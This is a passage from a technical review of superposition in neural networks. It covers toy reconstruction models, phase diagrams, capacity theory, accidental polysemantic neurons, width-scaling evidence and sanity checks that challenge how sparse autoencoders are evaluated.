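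Whether features count as linearly readable also depends on how success is measured. Suppose a layer of 1,000 dimensions holds 10,000 features whose directions form a tight frame, and 10 features are active on average, each with the value 1. The interference on a typical reading has a standard deviation of about 0.095, small enough that a threshold at ½ separates active from inactive features almost every time. But each feature is active on only one input in a thousand, so its own variance is about 0.001, and the variance of the interference is nine times larger. By the R² measure, the raw linear reading is therefore worse than always guessing the feature's average. The same features can be easy to read linearly in the sense Garg and colleagues use and still fail the test for linear superposition.

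Vompa argues that networks usually operate in the easier regime, where the width grows with k. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes random directions. In a real network, training determines the directions, and the data determine which features occur together. Frequent combinations could interfere less than random ones if training separates them, or more if it does not. Shi and colleagues note that a guarantee from compressed sensing likewise applies to a trained network only if its directions have the required property, which would need to be checked.

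A trained network can also use more than one of these decoders. Its next layer reads features in a single step, with a linear map and a simple non-linear function, but several layers together can do more. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of current language models, can carry out an iterative sparse-recovery algorithm. They could therefore pack features more densely than a one-step decoder can read, and a standard sparse autoencoder would miss some of them because its encoder takes only one step. The proof does not show whether training leads transformers to do this.

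## When trained toy models use superposition

A layer may be able to represent many more features than it has dimensions, but a trained network will not necessarily do so. Elhage and colleagues studied when this happens by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could check directly which features a network represented and which it left out.

### The reconstruction experiment

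Each input is a list f of n feature values. Every value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the other values. The list stands for the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. The small network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wf,\qquad \hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\top}h+b\big).$$

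The columns of W are the feature directions w<sub>i</sub>, so h is again a sum of directions weighted by feature values. Multiplying by W<sup>⊤</sup> takes the inner product of h with every direction, which gives one reading per feature. Elhage and colleagues used the same matrix to store and read the features (tied weights) so that there would be no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. A positive bias b lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not represent, and a negative one removes small amounts of interference. The final ReLU stands for the non-linear function that a real network would apply when it uses the features.

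Training minimizes the squared error, with a weight for each feature:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(f_i-\hat f_i)^2 .$$

The importance I<sub>i</sub> reflects that some features matter more to a task than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to an image classifier that has to distinguish many breeds of dog.

After training, the length of w<sub>i</sub> is close to 1 if the network represents feature i and close to 0 if it does not. The sum of the squared projections of all other features' directions onto w<sub>i</sub> is zero if no other feature shares its dimension.

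### Why a linear network keeps only m features

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. To explain its behaviour they adapted a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, which gives a loss of the form

$$L\;\sim\;\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2 .$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second is the cost of interference. Two features in one dimension show how they balance. Let the first feature have importance 1 and a direction of length 1, and let the second have importance I, which is at most 1. If the second feature has squared length v, the loss is

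$$I(1-v)^2+(1+I)\,v \;=\; I+(1-I)\,v+I\,v^2 .$$

This loss is never lower than I, the loss from leaving the second feature out. Larger linear networks likewise keep the m most important features, as principal component analysis would, and drop the others. Making the features rarer doesn't change this, because it shrinks the benefit and the interference by the same factor.

### Why a ReLU changes the balance

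With the ReLU, the loss is easiest to understand after sorting the inputs by the number of active features:

$$L=(1-p)^nL_0+p(1-p)^{n-1}L_1+p^2(1-p)^{n-2}L_2+\dots$$

L<sub>k</sub> is the total loss over all the ways to have exactly k features active. L<sub>0</sub> only penalizes positive biases. If the active feature has the value 1, the next term is

$$L_1=\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle w_i,w_j\rangle+b_j\big)^2 .$$

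L<sub>1</sub> has the same two parts as the linear loss, but the ReLU now sets negative interference to zero. If two features' directions point away from each other, neither feature affects the other's output when it is active alone. Their interference then first adds to the loss in L<sub>2</sub>, on inputs where both are active. For rare features, this term has a weight of about p², while the benefit of representing a feature has a weight of about p. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the benefit becomes ten times smaller and the interference penalty a hundred times smaller. In a linear network, both belong to L<sub>1</sub>, so rarity doesn't change their ratio.

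For two features in one dimension it is possible to calculate where the balance tips. Let the importances be 1 and I again, with I at most 1. If the network stores only the first feature and outputs the average of the second, the loss is I times the second feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the features in opposite directions, it makes an error only when both are active. Each reading then falls short by the smaller of the two values, which has a mean square of 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is better when

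$$p<\frac{4I}{2+5I} .$$

This threshold is 4/7 for equally important features and 0.16 when the second feature is a tenth as important. The 4/7 is higher than the ⅓ for the on-off features in the earlier one-dimensional example because the values here vary between 0 and 1, so a collision usually does less damage.

### From two features to five in a plane

In their best-known demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and left out the other three, as a linear network would. When each feature was active with probability 0.2, the network represented the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions. At probability 0.1, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners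 of a pentagon.

Unlike the opposite pairs, the pentagon has positive overlaps. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31, so an active feature also raises the readings of its two neighbours. For five equally important features with directions of length 1 and no biases, this interference contributes 0.95 to L<sub>1</sub>. Representing four of the features as two opposite pairs and omitting the fifth contributes 1. The pentagon's advantage is small with these settings, but training can increase it by adjusting the lengths and biases. Trained pentagons have slightly negative biases, which cut off some of the positive interference, and longer directions to compensate. A large negative bias would remove the interference completely but would also erase small true values.

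The pattern was similar in larger networks. With 20 features in 5 dimensions and importances that fell by 30% from one feature to the next, superposition began among the less important features and spread to the most important ones as p decreased. Networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions, whose importances fell by 10% at each step, seemed to show the same result on a larger scale. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research each reproduced the basic experiments independently.

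### The phase diagram

A network can ignore a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or store it in superposition. To map these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They kept the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They compared this map with a theoretical one, for which they calculated the loss of three candidate solutions: storing only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

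In both maps, the model ignores the second feature if it is unimportant and uses the dimension only for that feature if it is much more important than the first. A region of superposition separates these two cases and widens as the features become rarer. In the theoretical map, the best solution changes abruptly at each boundary because the loss curves of two solutions cross there. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning into ice.

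Some boundaries are sharper than others. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features without biases. He found that the best weights can move smoothly from one solution towards another, which explains a blurred area in the measured map. He also found a solution that the theoretical map omitted. When both features are important and often active, the best network gives them the same direction, with weights of about 1/√2, and outputs half their sum for each. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, compared with p²/3 for opposite directions, so merging is better when p is above 4/7. Because the merged features share a direction, an observer cannot tell from the network's activations which one is active.

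### Pairs, triangles and other shapes

If all features are equally important and equally rare, the only question is how the model arranges their directions. Elhage and colleagues studied this case with 400 features in 30 dimensions. The squared lengths of the directions add up to roughly the number of features represented, so m divided by this sum gives the number of dimensions per represented feature. This ratio stayed at ½ over a wide range of p, although the researchers had expected it to fall smoothly as features became rarer.

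To see what individual features were doing, they defined the dimensionality of a feature as

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j\langle\hat w_i,w_j\rangle^2},$$

where ŵ<sub>i</sub> is w<sub>i</sub> rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. In an opposite pair both features have D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a triangle the overlaps are −½, so D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The measured values clustered at fractions that match particular shapes:

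| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlap of two features | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −⅓ | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −½ | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 or −0.81 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | Mixed | ⅜ |

A standard result in geometry helps explain why ½ is so common. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps with one another, and m opposite pairs reach this limit. A network can therefore use as little as half a dimension per feature without any interference on inputs with one active feature. Packing features more tightly creates positive overlaps, as in the pentagon. Tetrahedra and triangles use more dimensions per feature, but their overlaps are weaker than those in a pair, so they cause less interference when several features are active.

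A 30-dimensional layer contains many of these small shapes, in subspaces that are perpendicular to one another. For example, five points spread over a sphere in three dimensions form a triangle with one point above it and one below. The triangle and the pair lie in perpendicular subspaces, so the triangle's features each have a dimensionality of ⅔ and the pair's have ½, rather than ⅗ for all five. Features in different shapes don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up in one reading. A layer with twice as many dimensions can also hold twice as many shapes. In the experiment, doubling m doubled the number of features the network learned.

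The shapes bend when features differ. With five features in a plane and p = 0.05, making one feature more frequent pushed the other features' directions away from its own, and making it rarer drew them closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out and placed the other four in two opposite pairs. Training did not always find the best solution, because gradient descent has difficulty moving from one shape to another, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. They suspected that the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" outside this toy model.

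### Capacity and marginal returns

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained the three outcomes as the division of a limited budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

$$C_i=\frac{\langle w_i,w_i\rangle^2}{\sum_j\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2} .$$

The capacity C<sub>i</sub> is the same quantity as the dimensionality D<sub>i</sub>. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between a feature's value and its linear reading. The features' capacities sum to at most m. To see this, let M = WW<sup>⊤</sup>. The denominator of C<sub>i</sub> is then w<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>Mw<sub>i</sub>, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C<sub>i</sub> ≤ w<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>M<sup>−1</sup>w<sub>i</sub>. (If M has no inverse, use the pseudoinverse.) Summed over all features, the right-hand side equals the rank of W, which is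 at most m.

Suppose that more capacity for a feature never increases the loss, and that some matrix W can realize every division of the budget. The best division then depends on the marginal return of each feature, the amount by which a little more capacity would reduce the loss. For some common threshold λ,

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\le\lambda & \text{if } C_i=0,\\ =\lambda & \text{if } 0<C_i<1,\\ \ge\lambda & \text{if } C_i=1.\end{cases}$$

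Features share dimensions only when their marginal returns to capacity are equal, because otherwise moving capacity from the feature with the lower return to the one with the higher would reduce the loss. This division is stable if returns diminish as a feature gains capacity, since moving capacity towards one feature then reduces the benefit of moving more. If returns increase instead, each move raises the benefit of the next, until one feature has a whole dimension and the other has none.

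Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>, using neurons that square their inputs. There are fewer neurons than features, and v<sub>i</sub> is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ. The expected loss is

$$L=(\kappa-1)\sum_i\big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2-v_i\big)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2 .$$

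Again the first sum is the benefit of representing features and the second is interference. With the variance fixed, rarer features take larger values when they are active, so κ grows in proportion to 1/p and the first sum gains weight. With the best length for each direction, the marginal return is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}=2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,C_i+2}\right)^{2} .$$

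This decreases with C<sub>i</sub> if κ is above 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian. If κ is below 3, it increases, so the m most important features get a dimension each and the rest get none. For a feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed over an interval centered on zero, κ is 9/(5p), so features can begin to share dimensions once p falls below 0.6.

The formula also shows how important a feature must be to get a dimension of its own. For example, a model might have three neurons and six features, five with importance 1 and a sixth with importance V. With p = 0.1, the sixth feature gets a full dimension if V is above about 2.1 and none if V is below about 0.18. With p = 0.01, these limits are about 2.5 and 0.02. When features are rarer, the network therefore represents many more unimportant features, but the importance needed for a full dimension barely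 changes.

Scherlis and colleagues also trained both their own network and Elhage and colleagues' network with three different non-linear functions. Under mild sparsity, features always switched abruptly between getting no dimension and getting a whole one, while under stronger sparsity there was a region where features shared dimensions. Capacity rose smoothly with importance in the sum-of-squares network, but in the reconstruction network it stayed close to ½ over a large area because of the opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, the reconstruction network kept features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others.

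The two networks also differ in geometry. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any matrix that uses the whole capacity budget divides the features into blocks, which lie in perpendicular subspaces. The reconstruction network usually has many small blocks, which are the pairs, triangles and other shapes. In the sum-of-squares network, all features that share dimensions belong to one large block with no simple shape. A suitable rotation can make each neuron represent only a few features if the blocks are small, but not if they are large. The capacity account therefore supports the general conditions for superposition, but not the idea that superposition always produces regular shapes.

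### Features that occur together

Interference has a weight of only p² if features are independent. Two features that always occur together are both active with probability p, and two that exclude each other are never active together. The limit of m features for linear networks also assumes independence.

Elhage and colleagues tested features with simple correlations. With two sets of two features in a plane, features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together got opposite ones. Three sets of two did not fit this way, and the features that occurred together ended up side by side. As p increased, these pairs merged one by one, each into a single direction representing its sum, and at p above about 0.5 the solution matched that of principal components analysis. In a larger network, with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the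 features within each set were nearly perpendicular even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

Text has much richer correlations than these. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with tied weights and a final ReLU, on about 1.6 million passages of Wikipedia text to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage. Each word is a feature, so the features are still known, but the correlations come from real language.

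An initial, smaller test used twelve artificial features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Correlated features can therefore produce either a circle or opposite pairs, depending on how much the network has to compress them.

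Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also matters because it favors projecting the data onto their m strongest components over relying on the ReLU to remove interference. Relying on the ReLU requires every direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n, compared with only m for the projection. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, these totals are 10,000 and 200. In the word experiment, words with related meanings formed clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

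Within these clusters, overlap helps reconstruction. The network reconstructs "Beatles" very poorly when no other word is active. On real passages, its reconstruction explains more than half of the word's variance, because words that occur with "Beatles" add to the network's output for it. In 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the reconstruction was better than for the word alone. The ReLU and a negative bias limit false positives when the related words appear without "Beatles". In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98 although no two were perpendicular.

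The same network can use both solutions for different words. With 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. Most of the words that met the threshold therefore still required a non-linear decoder, as in the original toy model.

A circle in the activations can also have a different cause. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using 1,000 cities and data in which no two cities were correlated. The network's city vectors formed a map, and linear probes predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probes' training with an R² of 0.98. The network needs no superposition to represent these two quantities, longitude and latitude. Replacing the activations along all other directions with their averages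 lowered its accuracy only from 98% to 93%, whereas removing the two coordinates lowered it to 22%. Whether a shape reflects superposition therefore depends on how one defines the features and on whether they occur together in the data.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

The hidden layer of the basic toy model has dimensions but no neurons in the strict sense. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to this layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. With p above about 0.5, each neuron represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and with p below 0.04 every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, enough for all ten features. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting. One weakness of the experiment is that the hidden ReLU does nothing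 useful for the task. If that layer has a bias, the network uses it to keep the neurons in their linear range.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can also form by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. In a randomly initialized network, each feature is by chance connected slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. Learning then strengthens each of the feature's weights in proportion to its size, while a penalty that favours sparse activations weakens them all by the same amount, so the largest weight grows and the rest disappear. If two unrelated features start with the same strongest neuron, both can end up on it.

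With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and the two features in a pair have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases, the two weights have opposite signs, so a final ReLU can keep the features apart and the arrangement persists. The expected number of polysemantic neurons from such accidents is therefore about n²/(4m). With 256 features, the estimate is about 64 for 256 neurons and 4 for 4,096 neurons, and simulations over this range agreed with it. The estimate falls to one at about 16,000 neurons.

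The simulations used inputs with only one active feature, so sharing a neuron caused no errors. If two features that shared a neuron were sometimes active together, errors would occur, and training might separate them. Shi and colleagues note that the results establish the mechanism in simplified settings, although Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models.

The accidental pairs meet the two-part definition of superposition, since their directions overlap and a decoder can recover both features. But they don't support the larger claim that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. They also complicate the use of a penalty on the hidden activations as a remedy for superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that such a penalty easily removes superposition from their toy models, but raises the loss. Lecomte and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind helps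 to create polysemantic neurons.

### The effects of squared error and tied weights

Squared error penalizes small interference only lightly, since an error of 0.1 adds a hundredth as much loss as an error of 1. The pentagon's narrow advantage over two opposite pairs, 0.95 against 1, depends on this. With absolute error, the figures would be 3.1 and 1, and opposite pairs would be clearly better.

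Language models train on cross-entropy, which penalizes them for giving the correct next token a low probability. In the earlier example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, this loss is lower when the neuron fires for two features than when it fires for one. The squared error of the predicted probabilities is ½ in both cases. The number of features per neuron in a toy model trained on squared error is therefore a poor guide to the number in a language model, even if both have equally sparse features.

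Tied weights mainly affect the angles between features. A separate decoder can read overlapping features without error, as in the "cat" and "happy" example, but a tied decoder reads each feature along its own direction, so every overlap adds interference. Training with tied weights therefore pushes independent features towards perpendicular directions even when there is room for all of them, while a network with separate matrices could leave them at many different angles without adding error. The regular shapes and measured dimensionalities depend on tying the weights. The limit on linear networks holds either way, because no linear decoder can fully recover more than m independent features. Elhage and colleagues also found superposition without tied weights, in a network that computes absolute values with separate input and output matrices. Prieto and colleagues left the untied case of their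 word experiment to future work, so it remains open whether correlated words would form the same clusters there.

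## Evidence for superposition in trained networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features of a trained language model, so researchers cannot apply the two-part definition of superposition to it as they can to a toy model. Instead, they usually test one of three claims:

1. A layer represents more features than it has dimensions.
2. Each feature has a single direction.
3. A sparse autoencoder finds the features that the network has.

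Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A layer could represent more features than it has dimensions even if some features needed a plane rather than a line, and even if a sparse autoencoder missed most of them. To show directly that a layer of 512 neurons has more features than dimensions, researchers would have to name at least 513 properties of text and read them all from that layer with one decoder. The properties would also have to vary independently enough that a few of them did not determine the rest.

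Shi and colleagues grade evidence by the strength of the claim it supports. A successful probe ranks near the bottom because it shows only that a decoder can read a property from the activations. Claims near the top require researchers to change a feature and measure the effect on the network's behavior.

### Neurons that respond to many phrases

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes that could use only a few neurons each. If a probe can detect a property from one neuron, the network may have dedicated that neuron to it, but if the probe needs several neurons, the property is spread across them. The researchers probed for more than 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

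They scored each probe by its precision (the share of its detections that are correct), its recall (the share of true cases it detects) and its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, a neuron that fires on all 100 mentions of "social security" and on 900 other phrases has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 score of 0.18. Such a neuron is either polysemantic or represents something more general than the probed feature. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something more specific, such as French nouns instead of French text.

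In the early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated phrases, and a weighted sum of a few neurons represented a particular phrase, such as "social security". In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to represent broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Toy models implement superposition with large weights and negative biases, and by this measure the first quarter of the neuron layers used much more superposition than the rest.

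This suggests that a layer has more features than dimensions, because language has far more multi-word phrases than a layer has neurons. But the researchers tested fewer properties than a layer has neurons, and perpendicular features would also be spread over several neurons if they were rotated away from the neuron axes. Probing also cannot show that a neuron has only one meaning, since the neuron may respond to something that nobody tested. Gurnee and colleagues therefore thought they could not draw firm conclusions about single-meaning neurons.

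### Thousands of directions from 512 neurons

Probing requires researchers to name the features in advance. Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to learn candidate features from the 512-neuron layer without labels. The 4,096 features they studied in detail included ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

The researchers set three criteria for a useful decomposition. A person should be able to describe which inputs activate a feature, and the description should hold on varied data, including inputs made up to test it. The feature's effect on later computation should fit the same description. Together, the features should account for a significant part of what the layer does. For each feature in 90 autoencoders, the researchers published the texts that activate it and its effects on the predicted tokens, so that readers could judge for themselves. They argued that the typical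 feature is interpretable and that several features have specific causal roles that no single neuron has. They also looked for a single metric that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does for most networks, but found none satisfactory.

This goes further than probing, because the features came from the data and the researchers examined their effects. But the researchers chose the size of each autoencoder, so the number 4,096 does not measure how many features the layer has. An autoencoder with enough candidate features could assign one to every training example, or learn combinations instead of components. For example, if a network represents three colors and three shapes with six directions, a large autoencoder may learn nine directions, one for each colored shape.

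Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, which suggests that the features are not accidents of one training run. They took no position on whether networks really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

### Wider models and smaller overlaps

Another kind of evidence is how a language model's loss depends on its width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues but gave the features unequal frequencies. In many experiments, the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i<sup>α</sup>, so a larger α made the rare features rarer. They controlled superposition by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay left only the most frequent features, while a reversed version, which pushed every direction towards length 1, kept them all.

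Without superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. If it represents the m most common features, the loss is proportional to the sum of the other features' frequencies, which falls as 1/m<sup>α−1</sup> for α above 1. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, so the squared error depends on the squared overlaps between directions. For many well-spread directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the width, which follows from the same limit as the Welch bound. If the feature frequencies stay fixed, doubling the width halves the loss.

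In trained toy models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024 dimensions, the loss fell as a power of the width. The exponents for three different feature frequency distributions were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, close to the predicted value of 1. The prediction fails when frequencies are very unequal (α above about 1.5), where the exponent rises to roughly 2(α − 1).

Language models train on cross-entropy instead of squared error, so Liu and colleagues gave a separate argument for them. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is the token's row in the model's last weight matrix, which turns the final activation vector into one score per token. Suppose all rows have length s and the activation vector has length 1 and points exactly along the correct token's row. If c<sub>j</sub> is the cosine between that row and the row of token j, the loss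 is

$$L=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j}e^{\,s c_j-s}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the incorrect tokens. For small overlaps, e<sup>sc<sub>j</sub></sup> is about 1 + sc<sub>j</sub> + s²c<sub>j</sub>²/2. The researchers argue that the sum of the middle terms depends on the language, because words that can continue the same sentence have similar directions, and not on the width. The squared terms are then the first to depend on the width, and they shrink as 1/m.

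To test the prediction, they measured the losses of models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) on four text collections and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L_0 ,$$

with a separate constant L<sub>0</sub> for each combination of family and collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies in these collections have an α close to 1, so a model that simply left out rare tokens should improve very slowly with width. Within this theory, the measured exponents therefore favor superposition.

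These results do not establish that superposition causes the improvement. Wider models in these families are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from processing in the layers could fall at a similar rate. Another theory predicts a loss proportional to 1/m from averaging many noisy copies of the same computation, although Liu and colleagues think it mainly applies to models with more capacity than they need. A more direct test would vary the amount of superposition in language models of the same width and depth. The researchers made this comparison in toy models of equal width, and stronger superposition gave a lower loss.

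The overlap measurements are weaker evidence than the exponent. The average squared overlaps in the language models roughly followed 1/m, but random directions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so an untrained matrix would do the same. More than 50,000 non-zero rows in a few thousand dimensions must overlap. The non-zero rows show that the model gives every token a direction, but they are little evidence about the more abstract features that the middle layers may represent.

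### Interpretable features in random networks

If a sparse autoencoder produces understandable features, this might reflect what the network learned or merely the structure of its input. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared the two by training autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and five versions of each:

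- the normal trained model,
- the model at the start of training,
- a version with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones,
- a version with random weights except for the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back,
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

The autoencoders worked on the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Each had 64 times as many latents (candidate features) as the stream has dimensions, and 32 latents were active on each token. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the latent based on examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge which marked tokens in other examples activated the latent. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

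In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to 0.5. The autoencoders' reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the two versions. The control result suggests that the scores overlap because a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and later random layers may preserve enough of it for a latent to recognize a particular word. A description such as "fires on the word *Tuesday*" is easy to confirm, so a latent like this could score well even in a random network.

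Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity was spread across different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, entropy stayed lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

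Heap and colleagues note two earlier results that conflict with theirs. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish trained from random one-layer models by such scores, and autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that the gap also existed in their smallest models but narrowed in larger ones, and that useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be rare in the data.

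These results undermine the inference that an autoencoder with a high average interpretability score has found features that the network learned to compute. They do not count against superposition itself, because even the untrained network has token features in superposition. Its random matrix maps a large vocabulary to a much smaller number of dimensions, which gives the tokens overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions, and only one token occurs at each position.

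### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the trained language model. They first tested four common types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The autoencoders had as many latents as the data had features, and the same average number active.

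When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance of the activations but recovered almost no features. One of them, BatchTopK, learned only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK allows exactly the same number of active latents on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. With very unequal frequencies, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

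This test is hard because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions and random directions, the interference on a reading is typically about half the size of a feature's value. Even an encoder given the true directions would often make mistakes. TopK nevertheless succeeded when the features were equally frequent, so the data contained enough information to find the directions in that case. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an encoder has learned the right features.

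For the tests on real activations, the researchers trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and repeated the experiments on another of its layers and on Llama-3-8B. Three restricted versions had the following constraints:

- Frozen decoder: the learned directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder trains.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may change, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
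- Frozen encoder: the weights that match latents to inputs stay random, while the thresholds and directions train.

Korznikov and colleagues compared them with fully trained autoencoders on four tests. Two covered reconstruction and automatic descriptions. In the third, they checked whether a single latent could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. In the fourth, they edited the model's representations by exchanging latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

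| Test | Fully trained | Restricted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | Soft-frozen 0.79, frozen encoder 0.60, frozen decoder 0.58 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | Soft-frozen 0.88 |
| Identifying a concept with one latent | 0.70 | Frozen decoder 0.70, frozen encoder 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | Soft-frozen up to 0.78, frozen encoder 0.63, frozen decoder 0.57–0.62 |

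The figures come from autoencoders with 160 to 320 active latents, and the reconstruction row comes from a different type of autoencoder than the other rows. About 30% of the latents in autoencoders with a frozen encoder also had description scores above 0.7.

Most of the closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are far from random after training. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far towards a feature perpendicular to its starting value reaches a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The versions with fully frozen parts explain much less variance and are worse at editing. They come close to the trained autoencoder only on the single-latent test. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size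 of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

The results weaken the claim that autoencoders find the network's own features, because directions that stayed close to random ones would have received nearly the same scores on several standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues call this a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They propose requiring new autoencoder designs to beat the restricted versions by a clear margin.

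### Features that need more than one dimension

The experiments so far mostly assume that a feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) presents evidence that this is not always true. It uses sparse autoencoders to search for multi-dimensional features that do not split into separate one-dimensional ones. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the representations of the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles.

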